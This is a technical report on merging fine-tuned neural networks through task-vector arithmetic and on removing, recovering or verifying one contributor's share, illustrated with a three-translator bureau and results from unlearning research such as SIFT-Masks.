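# Separating one principal's contribution back out of merged neural network weights

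## What merged weights are and what it means to separate them

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine a network's behaviour. The merged network is the same size as each of the original networks and takes the same amount of computation to run. The original networks can come from different people or organisations, and a contributor may later want to withdraw. Withdrawal then needs a definition, because everyone's contributions are combined in a single list of numbers.

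Suppose three translators, Anna, Bruno and Carol, run a small bureau. Each has a personal AI model adapted from the same openly published one: Anna's to legal texts, Bruno's to machine manuals, and Carol's to medical leaflets and her clients' habits. They merge the three models into one assistant for all the bureau's work. A year later Carol leaves. She wants the bureau's model to stop drawing on her work. She also wants her own assistant back, since she deleted her copy after the merge, and some proof that nothing of hers remains in the bureau's model.

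Anna, Bruno and Carol are the principals in this case. A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf someone has adapted a model.

### Task vectors and the merging formula

Training a large network from nothing is expensive, so adaptation usually starts from a base model, which some laboratory has already trained on broad data. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more particular set of examples, such as Carol's leaflets, and shifts the weights a little. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave that shift a name. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, number by number, and the result is the task vector:

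τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

Here θ is the list of all a model's weights, and a task vector τ is a list of the same length. In this report, a task vector records one principal's update. Adding it to the base model's weights at full strength exactly reproduces the fine-tuned model, so anyone who has the base model and Carol's task vector can reconstruct Carol's model.

Merging adds several task vectors to one base. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, a theoretical paper, writes the operation in a form equivalent to this one (*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025)):

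θ(merged) = θ(base) + Σ λᵢτᵢ

The sum runs over the principals, and the coefficient λᵢ scales principal i's update. Task arithmetic means merging and editing models by adding, scaling and subtracting task vectors. Ilharco and colleagues mostly used one common λ and chose its value on held-out validation data. *DivMerge* (Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues, 2025) gives each task vector its own coefficient or, in a finer version, a separate coefficient for every layer. When every λ equals 1/n, the base model's weights cancel out and the result is the plain average of the n fine-tuned models.

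To see why separation is difficult, suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in Anna's model, 0.47 in Bruno's and 0.58 in Carol's. The three task vectors then hold +0.06, −0.03 and +0.08 at that position. If every λ is 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.5 × (0.06 − 0.03 + 0.08) = 0.555. Someone who has the merged model, the base model and the coefficients can calculate that the task vectors add up to 0.11, but infinitely many sets of three numbers have that total. They need a record of Carol's +0.08 to subtract her contribution, and can only estimate it otherwise.

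The merged model usually does each job slightly worse than the specialist did. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on eight tasks, including recognising car models, traffic signs and satellite photographs, and measured the merged model's accuracy on each task as a percentage of the specialist's. Merging two task vectors kept 98.9% on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. This loss is called interference when the other principals' updates cause it.

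Several later methods try to reduce interference by altering the task vectors before adding them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a survey from Tencent, describes two of the best known. TIES-Merging discards the small entries of each task vector, takes a majority vote at every position on whether the weight should go up or down, and combines only the entries that agree with the vote. DARE drops most entries at random and scales up the rest. Under TIES, Carol's task vector can determine whether one of Anna's entries is kept, so the merged weights no longer split neatly into one term per person.

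### Why the models must share a starting point

It is a little surprising that averaging works, because a network's output depends non-linearly on its weights, and the midpoint between two good settings could easily be a bad one. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) gives a way to check, which is to measure the error along the straight line between the weights of two trained networks of the same shape. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average of the errors at its two ends. If the barrier is about zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, and their average, the midpoint of the line, works about as well as they do.

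Models fine-tuned from one base tend to pass this test, partly because they lie close together. Song and Zheng give a bound that makes the point. Let ℓ be the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and let K be a limit on how sharply it can curve. Then

ℓ(average) − ½[ℓ(θ₁) + ℓ(θ₂)] ≤ (K/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The possible damage from averaging shrinks with the square of the distance between the models, so halving the distance cuts it to a quarter. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way from the base, which keeps the possible damage small. But the bound covers one loss at a time. Bruno's model may do poorly on Anna's legal texts, and then the bound allows the averaged model to be mediocre at her work. In experiments, merged models often do better than the bound guarantees. Song and Zheng consider it an open question why the region of low loss around a large pretrained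 model is broad enough to hold such different adaptations.

Besides the distance between them, models with different starting points are hard to merge because the units inside a layer have no natural order. If the units are shuffled and their connecting weights rearranged to match, the network computes exactly the same function. A network with L hidden layers of n units each therefore has (n!)ᴸ equivalent versions, which is more than 3.6 million for a single layer of ten units. Two networks trained from different random numbers end up with unrelated orders, so averaging their weights combines units that respond to different features. Fine-tuning from a common base avoids this because each unit largely keeps the role it acquired in the original training.

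Kinderman, Hubara and colleagues (2025), in *Foldable SuperNets*, tried the harder case of merging transformers (the architecture behind current language models) that had different starting points and different tasks. They report that traditional merging methods "fail catastrophically" in this case. They instead train a larger network that contains both originals, then fold it down to the size of one. Other methods align the models by reordering their units before averaging. Crisostomi (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, reports accuracy gains of up to 20% from aligning five models at once, though those models had all learned the same task. The simple formula therefore requires a shared base, but extra work can sometimes make up for not having one. If Carol's assistant had come from a different company's base model, the bureau could not have merged it by adding task vectors.

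### How widely merging is in use

Song and Zheng write that merging has gone from a niche technique to a mainstream part of language-model development. Their industrial example is Kimi k1.5, whose developers used merging to transfer the abilities of a model that reasons at length to one that gives shorter answers. According to Crisostomi, roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of language models, are merged. That figure is weak evidence of how common merging is among models that companies keep private.

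The two main uses of merging involve different numbers of principals. According to Crisostomi, companies often fine-tune a model several times for the same task and average the results, so there is only one principal and no one who could leave. The open-source community more often merges models that strangers have fine-tuned for different tasks, usually without seeing the training data. Federated learning is even closer to the translation bureau. Each participant trains a local copy of a shared model on private data, and a central server averages the copies in proportion to how much data each participant has. If every copy starts from the same weights, a single round is equivalent to the merging formula with each λ equal to one participant's fraction of the data.

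### Joint weights and joint goals

"Merging" has an older meaning in discussions of advanced AI, and it concerns goals. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list post, started from two corporations that want to cooperate. They can trade, and pay for bargaining, for enforcing contracts and for opportunities missed because neither knows what the other knows. Or they can merge, which avoids some of those costs but brings the trouble of keeping managers and staff faithful to the new company's interests. Dai thought two AIs would find merging more attractive than corporations do. They could build a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical measures of how much each values an outcome), and hand over all their information and assets to it:

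U(joint) = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂

Each AI would only have to verify once, during construction, that the new AI would pursue the agreed function. Dai suggested that this might lead a whole society of AIs to merge voluntarily into one agent.

The "weight" w in this formula is a bargaining share, not a neural network weight. Dai's third AI could have an entirely new design, with no parameters copied from either parent. He also considered minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. Each could adopt the combined utility function and remain separate, without combining any network weights. Conversely, averaging the weights of Anna's and Bruno's models does not in general average the models' aims, because behaviour is not a linear function of weights. It is also unclear whether a trained network contains anything as explicit as a utility function to average.

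The two senses overlap in one case. Song and Zheng describe work that interpolates between the weights of a model trained to be helpful and one trained to be harmless, to choose a compromise between those objectives. Intermediate mixtures often score better on overall preference measures than either original model. Even there, the arithmetic acts on weights, and the experimenters have to measure the compromise between goals afterwards.

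Merging weights makes an agreement much harder to leave. If two separate models share a goal, ending the agreement leaves each model's weights intact, although each keeps what it has learned from the other. Once Carol's update is merged, however, it no longer exists separately within the weights, and ending the agreement does not change them.

### Removal, recovery and assurance

Carol's three requests are easy to confuse, but each needs different work. Removal means producing the combined model that Anna and Bruno would have had without her. Recovery means reconstructing her own model from the merged weights. Assurance means having good grounds to believe that removal left no residue (any remaining influence of hers).

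If Anna and Bruno still have their own fine-tuned models on file, they can merge those two afresh and delete the old merge. This removes Carol's contribution completely, but she still has no assistant. If Carol instead finds an old backup, she has her model again, but the bureau's model still uses her work. The bureau might also have stored a mask for each principal, which is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight, that selects which merged weights to use for that principal. Carol's mask might give her something close to her old model, but it would not remove her contribution from the merged one.

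Giving Carol a copy of the merged model would not count as recovery either, because the copy would also contain Anna's and Bruno's contributions. *No Task Left Behind* (Marczak, Magistri et al., 2025) also notes that merged models still perform significantly worse than the specialist models that went into them.

Carol may lack assurance even after a perfect removal. She sees only the program's answers, so she cannot easily tell whether the bureau replaced the weights or merely told the old model to decline medical work. Copies of the old merged weights may also survive, and the removal can then make it easy for someone else to recover her contribution. Suppose Bruno keeps the old merged weights, and the bureau made the new ones by deleting Carol's term and changing nothing else. Subtracting the new weights from the old leaves Carol's λτ. Bruno can divide this by λ and add the base model to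 get her personal assistant.

Removal is also different from making the model bad at the departing principal's work. Ilharco and colleagues tested negation, which subtracts a task vector to weaken the behaviour it encodes. They subtracted the vector from a base model that had never received the update that vector represents. For the largest of their three image models, average accuracy on the eight target tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general object-recognition test used as a control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Training the model to increase its error on the target tasks instead lowered target accuracy to 3.9%, but it also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

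Negation suppressed the skill well, but the result is far from a network that never had the fine-tuning, which scores 64.8%. If a bureau model were conspicuously worse at medical leaflets than the public base model, that would be a sign that somebody like Carol had contributed to it.

### The retrained reference

The right standard for removal is the retrained reference, a model built by the same procedure without the departing principal. This idea is central to machine unlearning, the study of removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Unlearning is exact if the result matches the retrained reference by construction, and approximate otherwise.

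For a plain merge, "retrained" overstates the work. Nobody has to train anything, provided the remaining task vectors are at hand:

θ(reference) = θ(base) + Σ λ′ᵢτᵢ, summed over everyone except Carol

The coefficients carry a prime because they may differ from the old ones. In the one-weight example, deleting only Carol's term gives 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.515. But if 0.7 would have worked best for a merge of Anna and Bruno alone, the reference value is 0.521. The difference of 0.006 is residue because Carol's presence influenced the choice of 0.5, even though her term is gone. In some methods this influence is quite direct. Touayouch and colleagues, for example, choose all the coefficients together to minimise the total difference between the merged model's outputs and each specialist's outputs on that specialist's own kind of input, so Carol's leaflets help to set Anna's coefficient.

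The reference model also determines how much skill at Carol's work the bureau may fairly keep. Ilharco and colleagues observed that a task vector for reading handwritten digits also improves accuracy on photographs of house numbers, which it was never trained on. If Anna had contributed the training on handwritten digits and Carol the training on house numbers, the reference model would still read house numbers better than the base model does, because of Anna's contribution. Any skill at Carol's work that remains after separation is therefore evidence of residue only if it exceeds the reference model's.

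DARE drops entries at random, so merging the same task vectors twice produces different weights. The reference is therefore a range of models, and it would be too strict to require the cleaned weights to match any one of them exactly. Producing the reference also takes more computation if the bureau trained its assistant further after the merge, because that training would have to be repeated without Carol's contribution.

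## Subtracting a contribution that was recorded or can be rebuilt

To subtract one principal's contribution from a merge, the bureau needs the base model's weights, that principal's task vector, the coefficient that multiplied it, and the rule that combined it with the others. If the bureau has all four and nobody has trained the merged weights since, removing the contribution takes one subtraction and usually one rescaling.

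Subtraction needs the right coefficient as well as the right vector. Suppose the merge added a third of Carol's update, but the bureau misremembers the coefficient and subtracts half. The new weights then contain minus one sixth of her update, which is a weak form of negation and will probably make the model worse at medical leaflets than the retrained reference.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that Anna leaves this time, and shrink each network to four weights. The three task vectors are

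A = (0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.1)

B = (0.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0)

C = (−0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3)

An averaging merge adds their mean, (0.1, 0.067, 0.067, 0.133), to the base model. Taking out A/3 leaves (−0.033, 0.133, 0.067, 0.1), which is (B + C)/3. No trace of A's numbers remains, but the result is still wrong. A merge of Bruno and Carol alone would have added (B + C)/2, or (−0.05, 0.2, 0.1, 0.15). The subtraction left a divisor of three in place for two people, so both of their updates are a third weaker than they should be. The correct formula undoes the division first:

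remainder = (n · mean − A)/(n − 1)

Here 3 · mean is (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4). Subtracting A gives (−0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3), and half of that is the right answer.

The formula varies slightly with the merge method. In federated learning, removing a participant who holds a share w of the data leaves (mean − w·A)/(1 − w), and w = 1/3 gives the formula above. If the merge multiplied every task vector by a fixed 0.4, the bureau subtracts 0.4·A and does not rescale the rest. For a plain average, the bureau needs the merged weights and Anna's complete fine-tuned model, but not the base model.

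Many principals will have an adapter instead of a complete model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix alone and learns two thin matrices, P and Q, whose product PQ is the update. This saves a great deal of storage, but it creates a trap for anyone who averages the P's and the Q's separately. With two principals the merged update becomes

¼(P₁Q₁ + P₁Q₂ + P₂Q₁ + P₂Q₂)

and subtracting the first principal's own product leaves two cross terms that still contain their numbers. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), a computer-vision project, avoids this by placing the factors side by side in one larger adapter, so that their product is exactly the weighted sum of the individual updates. On the three layers that the developers checked, the largest discrepancy was about 4 × 10⁻⁹. In an adapter of this kind, removal means deleting one person's block and adjusting the other coefficients. The price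 is that the adapter grows with every contributor.

### What rounding adds

The formulas above assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1. Weights never differ this much in size, but developers usually store them in less precise formats, where smaller differences cause the same error.

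Between 0.5 and 1, the common 16-bit format BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/256, so neighbouring values are about 0.0039 apart. Suppose the base weight is 0.75, the merge adds updates at full strength, and Anna and Bruno each contribute +0.0015. The sum, 0.753, rounds up to 0.7539. The bureau later subtracts Anna's 0.0015 and gets 0.7524, which also rounds to 0.7539. If Bruno had been the only contributor, the sum would have been 0.7515, which rounds down to 0.75. The cleaned weight is therefore one step above the reference, although every record was correct.

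A rounding step that is small relative to a weight can still be large relative to the update being merged. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) merged a deliberately small LoRA update into a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. The median change was 1.5% of a rounding step, and only 2.6% of the entries were big enough to change the stored weight. The change that reached the BF16 weights had 34% of the update's length and pointed in a rather different direction (cosine of about 0.26). In NVIDIA's compressed release of the same model, which mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, 7% of the length reached the stored weights, and the 4-bit layers did not change.

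Subtracting the recorded update from those BF16 weights and keeping the result at high precision would leave the weights farther from the base model, at about 0.97 update lengths compared with 0.34 before, because most of the recorded update was never in the weights. With a single contributor, rounding the result back to BF16 restores the original weights, since each is within half a step of its original value. With several contributors, rounding can leave a weight one step off, as it did for Bruno.

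Sandha and colleagues chose an extreme case. Larger updates survive better, and in their run the surviving share rose from 7% after five training steps to 38% at the end. Rounding can still change a model's behaviour, however. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared models whose adapters had been rounded into BF16 weights with the same models running the adapters separately. To pass, the two versions had to give matching answers on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts and have nearly equal headline scores. Only 3 of 51 models passed, though agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1% and most score differences were small. At 4 bits, the adaptation can almost disappear. In *Scale-QLoRA* (2026), simple merges scored 75.6% and 74.4%, compared with 74.0% and 73.9% for the unadapted base models.

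The remedy is to keep an archive copy of the merged sum at 32 bits or more, subtract the contribution from that copy, and round once at the end. The cleaned model then goes through the same rounding as the reference would have. A bureau that wants a bit-for-bit match can store the sum as integers on a fixed scale, because subtracting an integer exactly reverses adding it. *Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2026) uses such integer sums for a simpler model that sorts data points into groups.

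### Merge rules that break subtraction

De Jorge, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Task Alignment*, write most merging methods as one formula:

θ(merged) = θ(base) + Σ λᵢ ⊙ φ(τᵢ)

The function φ alters each task vector before the addition, for example by deleting small entries, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so that each weight can have its own coefficient. The bureau can subtract Anna's term if it can compute that term from her vector and settings fixed in advance. But if any contributor's term depends on what the others contributed, subtracting Anna's gives the wrong result.

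One principal's contribution can be subtracted after averaging or task arithmetic with fixed coefficients. The same is true of Breadcrumbs, which drops the largest and smallest entries of each task vector, and STAR, which simplifies each principal's weight matrices separately. It is also true of DARE, which deletes entries at random, provided the random seed was saved. Subtraction doesn't work for Consensus, because it keeps a weight only if that weight matters to more than one principal. It also doesn't work for TSV and Iso, which analyse all the principals' matrices together, or for AdaMerging, which tunes every coefficient on the behaviour of the whole merge.

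*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest example of how a record can become useless. It typically trims each task vector to the largest 20% of its entries. For each weight, it then adds up the surviving entries and takes the sign of the total, so one large update can outweigh several small ones. Finally, it averages only the entries with that sign.

Leaving trimming aside, suppose one weight has updates of +0.5 from Anna, −0.2 from Bruno and −0.1 from Carol. The total is +0.2, so the merge elects the positive sign. Only Anna's update is positive, so the merged update is +0.5. When Anna leaves, subtracting her +0.5 gives 0, but merging Bruno's and Carol's updates alone would have elected the negative sign and produced −0.15. The original merge discarded their values, so they cannot be recovered using Anna's record. Any two negative updates whose sizes add up to less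 than 0.5 would have given the same +0.5, so the correct answer could lie anywhere between 0 and −0.25.

The bureau can still remove Anna exactly if it kept Bruno's and Carol's vectors, by merging those two again. Alternatively, it could have kept running totals for every weight, storing the sum and count of the positive updates and the sum and count of the negative ones. In the example, these are +0.5 from one person and −0.3 from two. Subtracting Anna's +0.5 leaves no positive updates, so the merged value becomes the average of the negative ones, −0.3/2 = −0.15, which is correct. This method takes two extra lists of sums and two of counts, however many principals there are, and one person's trimmed vector is then again enough to remove them.

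Two other rules that Yadav and colleagues use for comparison work in the same way. Fisher merging gives each principal a separate importance score F for every weight and computes

θ(merged) = Σ Fᵢθᵢ / Σ Fᵢ

The bureau cannot subtract Anna's part from the merged weights alone, because her scores also changed the denominator. If it also has the total of the scores on file, it can recover the numerator and subtract her part from both the numerator and the denominator. RegMean has the same structure, with matrices in place of scores, but it requires storing statistics about as large as the model for each principal.

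Subtraction also works for some models that were never merged. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) describes clients who share a fixed network and train only a linear final layer by regularised least squares. The best final layer depends only on two sums over the data, so deleting a client's data means subtracting its contribution from those sums and solving again. The result is exact only because the shared network was never trained on the clients' data.

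Rules that mix contributions exist because they often work better. With validation data for tuning, TIES-Merging beat the best competing method by 0.7 to 3.6 percentage points in the five main settings that Yadav and colleagues tried. That gain might be worth having for three translators, who can easily store three task vectors and merge again. It is harder to justify for a service that would have to do the same for hundreds of contributors.

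### Rebuilding the vector with SIFT-Masks

A service of that size may not want to store a model for everyone. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the merged sum, discarding the individual models, and recreating one only when its owner leaves. The service fine-tunes the base model on that person's data again, gets the same task vector as before, and subtracts it. Because the service stores a sum, it can rescale the result by dividing by the new number of people.

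The second training run has to reproduce the first exactly, because any difference between the two task vectors stays in the merged weights. Kuo and colleagues therefore fix the random seeds, use deterministic versions of the low-level graphics-card routines, and require the same software and hardware. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged the order of the examples, the learning rates and the seeds, reset the random number generators before every small batch, and kept to one graphics card and one software environment. A rerun then reproduced all 2,775,208,960 numbers in a language model. When he trained a smaller model on the same retained examples but packed them into different batches, the weights came out different. PyTorch, the software he used, does not guarantee identical results across versions or machines, so anyone who promises to rebuild a task vector in five years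 would also have to keep the original hardware and software working.

X tested an alternative, replaying a joint training run with the departing person's examples blanked out. Removing a random 5% of the data this way took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. Replay must start from a state saved before the first example to be forgotten. If m such examples are scattered at random, about m/(m + 1) of the training must be repeated on average, which is 95% for twenty examples. Merging avoids this repetition because each person's training is a separate run.

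Exact removal is of little use if the merged model performs badly, and plain averaging of many models can leave the result nearly useless. TOFU is a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, for each author and averaged the copies. The averaged model gave the correct answers a probability of 11.1%, the same as the base model before fine-tuning.

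Masks can recover much of the performance lost in merging by switching off, for each person, the merged weights that hurt their task. But the usual masks depend on the merged model, so they all go out of date whenever someone leaves. To recompute them, the service would need everyone's individual model, which it has discarded.

SIFT-Masks (SIFT stands for sign-fixed tuning) avoids this by choosing the signs before anyone trains. The service draws a random sign for each weight. During fine-tuning, it resets to zero any task vector entry whose sign differs from the one drawn. Each person's mask then marks their non-zero entries, so nobody else's data affects it.

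If the list is (+, +, −, +), applying it to the three vectors above changes A to (0.4, 0, 0, 0.1) and C to (0, 0.1, 0, 0.3), and leaves B unchanged. The sum is (0.5, 0.4, −0.2, 0.4). Subtracting A leaves (0.1, 0.4, −0.2, 0.3), which is exactly the sum of the other two, and Bruno's mask is still (1, 1, 1, 0). The signs were not chosen by vote, so Anna's vector did not affect which of the others' entries were kept. In the real method the clipping happens during training, so the remaining entries can adjust to compensate.

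SIFT-Masks has good accuracy, considering that each person loses close to half of their weights at random. On TOFU, its probability of giving the correct answer was between 94% and 99% in different runs, while TALL-masks, which computes its masks from the merged model, reached 50.3% in the paper's broadest comparison. With 500 Reddit users, where the task was to guess the forum from a comment, SIFT-Masks scored 80%, TALL-masks 74% and plain averaging 61%. With 500 Stack Overflow users, the scores were 76%, 71% and 66%. Kuo and colleagues write that their method wins in every combination of model and dataset, but their table has exceptions, such as a small Llama model on Reddit, where TALL-masks scored 60.3% and SIFT-Masks 51.8%.

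The largest experiment merged the models of 2,500 Reddit users, using LoRA adapters on FLAN-T5-Large, which has about 700 million parameters. The runs that fine-tuned whole models, of up to 1.5 billion parameters, included at most 500 people. SIFT-Masks reached 82%, compared with 86% for the separate adapters, and used 3 gigabytes of storage instead of 95. A single model trained on everyone's data scored 74%. Reddit suits the method because users post similar comments in different forums, so one model cannot fit them all. On Stack Overflow, where people's data are more alike, joint training did better than SIFT-Masks.

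Kuo and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on BBC news articles, with one adapter per article. On questions about the retained articles, SIFT-Masks scored 48.6 after removal, compared with 55.0 for a model retrained without the deleted articles and 27.3 and 40.5 for two approximate unlearning methods. Verbatim recall of the deleted text was 18.8 for SIFT-Masks and 20.8 for the retrained model. The approximate methods reduced it to 4.9 and 1.2, far below the retrained model's score, which is the kind of overshoot that negation produces.

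### What removal costs under each rule

Kuo and colleagues measure the work a departure causes by the number of people whose data the service must train on again. They assume that the service keeps individual task vectors only if the method needs them. Besides the merging methods, they include two that keep several models. SISA trains separate models on random portions of the data and combines their outputs, while APA first groups the data by content. Among the merging methods, Localize-and-Stitch sparsifies each model separately before merging, while EMR-merging, like TALL-masks, uses the merged model to help build masks.

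| Method | People's data to retrain on for one departure | Storage, in model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all data | T | 1 |
| SISA | T/S | S |
| APA | T | S |
| Plain averaging | 1 | 1 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 1 | 1 |
| TIES-Merging | T | 1 |
| TALL-masks, EMR-merging | T | 1 + T/32 |
| SIFT-Masks | 1 | 1 + T/32 |

T is the number of people who remain and S is the number of portions. The 32 appears because a mask uses one bit per weight, while the model uses 32. For 500 people, the masks take up about sixteen times as much space as the model. The entry for TIES-Merging is T because nothing is stored besides the merged weights; keeping running totals like those described above would reduce it to 1. Kuo and colleagues found that TIES-Merging beat plain averaging only for about four or five models and did worse as the number grew, so a large service loses little by avoiding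 it.

The paper's main claim is that SIFT-Masks needs up to 250 times less computation for removal, a figure based on deleting 500 people one after another. Retraining a joint model after each deletion means going through 499 people's data, then 498, and so on, or about 125,000 people's worth of data in all, while unmerging handles each person once. For a single removal, the gap in training steps is smaller, up to a factor of 40, because a joint model took at most 800 steps and one person's model took 20. TALL-masks would need 9,980 steps.

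Merging also takes more training at the start, because 500 separate runs of 20 steps add up to 10,000 steps. If joint training takes its full 800 steps every time, the merged system uses fewer steps in total from about the twelfth departure onward. A service that expects only two or three people to leave would use fewer steps by retraining jointly after each departure.

### Keeping the data or keeping the vector

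To rebuild a task vector, the service must still have the departing person's data. Kuo and colleagues state this as an assumption of the method, and say that exact removal is impossible once the data are gone. If Carol withdraws because her clients want their leaflets deleted, the bureau has to train on those leaflets once more before it can delete them. If it had already deleted them after the merge, it could not remove her contribution this way.

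Storing the task vector avoids the problem and doesn't require old hardware. For three translators it is clearly the better choice. It takes more space at scale, but perhaps less than one would expect. Each of the 2,500 Reddit adapters is 38 megabytes, though Kuo and colleagues estimate that full-sized models would take about 7 terabytes in total.

A stored vector is as sensitive as Carol's assistant. The bureau could give Carol the only copy, and she would hand it over when she leaves. The bureau would then need to check that she had supplied the right vector, since subtracting a different one would damage the model for everyone else. It could do this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the vector computed at the time of the merge, which would reveal nothing useful about the weights. After the subtraction, the bureau should delete its copy of the vector, her mask and the old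 merged weights.

Both arrangements require that someone fine-tuned each principal's model separately. *Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) starts instead from a network trained on everyone's examples at once. No group ever had a separate task vector, so the method has to estimate one before subtracting it, and the result is only approximate.

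## Joint effects and training after the merge

Subtracting Anna's recorded update gives the right weights, but it does not show how much of the bureau's translation quality came from her. Her update may have had a larger effect in combination with Bruno's than alone. And if the bureau kept training its assistant after the merge, subtracting her update no longer gives the right weights, because the later training started from weights that already included it.

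### Effects that do not add up

Take a network with just two weights, u and v, whose output for an input x is u·v·x. In the base model both weights are 1. Anna's fine-tuning adds 1 to u, and Bruno's adds 2 to v. For x = 1 the outputs are:

| Model | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anna only | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Bruno only | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Subtracting 1 from u is enough to remove Anna's change, and the output falls from 6 to 3, exactly what Bruno's model produces by itself. But her contribution to the output was 1 if she joined first and 3 if she joined last, and Bruno's was 2 if he joined first and 4 if he joined last. Their separate gains add up to 3, but the merge raised the output by 5. The remaining 2 is the product of their two changes, so neither person produced it alone.

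Real networks contain many products like this. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights, and attention in a transformer multiplies two learned transformations of the same text.

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is a standard way to divide a joint gain. It averages each person's contribution over all the orders in which the group could have joined. Anna's is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and Bruno's is (2 + 4)/2 = 3, which together make up the gain of 5. For n people, write G(S) for the performance of a merge of the group S. Then

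Shapley value of i = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ G(S and i) − G(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that excludes person i, and the first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The calculation requires scoring eight models for three translators, 1,024 for ten, and more than a billion for thirty. Building each merged model takes only additions, but scoring it also requires testing it.

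A Shapley value is the wrong target for removal, though it may be a fair basis for dividing a fee. Subtracting Anna's Shapley value of 2 from the output would leave 4, but the retrained reference gives 3. Even a correct removal can make Bruno's work worse, since his update added 4 to the output alongside hers but adds only 2 without it.

### Weight disentanglement

Contributions would be much easier to tell apart if each update changed the model's behaviour only on its owner's kind of input. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this property weight disentanglement. Suppose each principal t has a task vector τₜ and a set of inputs Dₜ, and no input belongs to two sets. The model f is weight disentangled if

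f(x; θ(base) + Σ αₜτₜ) = g₀(x) + Σ gₜ(x; αₜτₜ)

where gₜ is zero for every input outside Dₜ, and g₀ is zero for every input inside any of the sets. The α's are the merging coefficients. On a legal text only Anna's term can be non-zero, so the merged model gives the same output as the base model with her update alone. On a text of nobody's kind, it gives the base model's output. Anna's departure then changes nothing for Bruno, and her contribution is the same in every order of joining.

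The definition allows the functions gₜ to be nonlinear and the model to perform poorly on the tasks, but it requires the tasks to have separate inputs. That requirement is hard to meet in translation. A contract for the sale of a printing press may include ten pages of technical specifications, and both Anna's and Bruno's updates should affect how the model translates it. The product example has the same problem, because both updates act on the same input.

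Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far a real model is from the ideal by defining a disentanglement error for two tasks. It is the rate at which adding the second task vector changes the model's predictions on the first task's inputs, plus the same rate with the tasks swapped. In their tests on CLIP, an image model pretrained by matching pictures with captions, the error was small close to the base model and rose once the coefficients went above 1, which helps to explain why the best merging coefficients are usually below 1.

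The property seems to come from pretraining. Specialists fine-tuned from random weights reached an average accuracy of 48.5% on eight tasks, but the merged model scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%.

### What linearised fine-tuning changes

For a small change τ in the weights, calculus gives a straight-line approximation of the output:

f(x; θ(base) + τ) ≈ f(x; θ(base)) + τ · ∇f(x; θ(base))

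The gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. In the product example, the gradient is (1, 1) at the base model, so the approximate output is 1 plus Anna's change plus Bruno's. Under this approximation, the merged model's output is 4 instead of 6, and Anna contributes 1 whether her change is added first or last.

In a linear model, contributions add up, but one person's update can still change the model's outputs on another person's data. Bruno's update τ leaves the outputs on Anna's legal texts unchanged only if τ · ∇f(x) is zero for every one of her texts x. In the linearised product example, τ · ∇f(x) is 2, so the output changes.

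Some researchers had suggested that ordinary fine-tuning already stays within the range where the straight line is accurate, because it moves the weights so little. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues checked this by putting ordinary task vectors into the linearised version of CLIP. Accuracy on the individual tasks dropped significantly, so ordinary fine-tuning must depend on the curved part of the function as well. They then fine-tuned the linearised model directly, which lets training find the best task vector for that model. For the smallest of their three networks, the results over eight tasks were:

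| Method | Merged accuracy | Share of specialists' accuracy kept | Target accuracy after negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, linearised afterwards | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% |

The base model scored 48.4% on these tasks. In the negation test, ImageNet accuracy stayed between 60.3% and 60.8% for all three methods, so linearised fine-tuning produced a vector that suppresses its own task more precisely. The advantage in merged accuracy was smaller for the largest network (88.5% compared with 85.1%).

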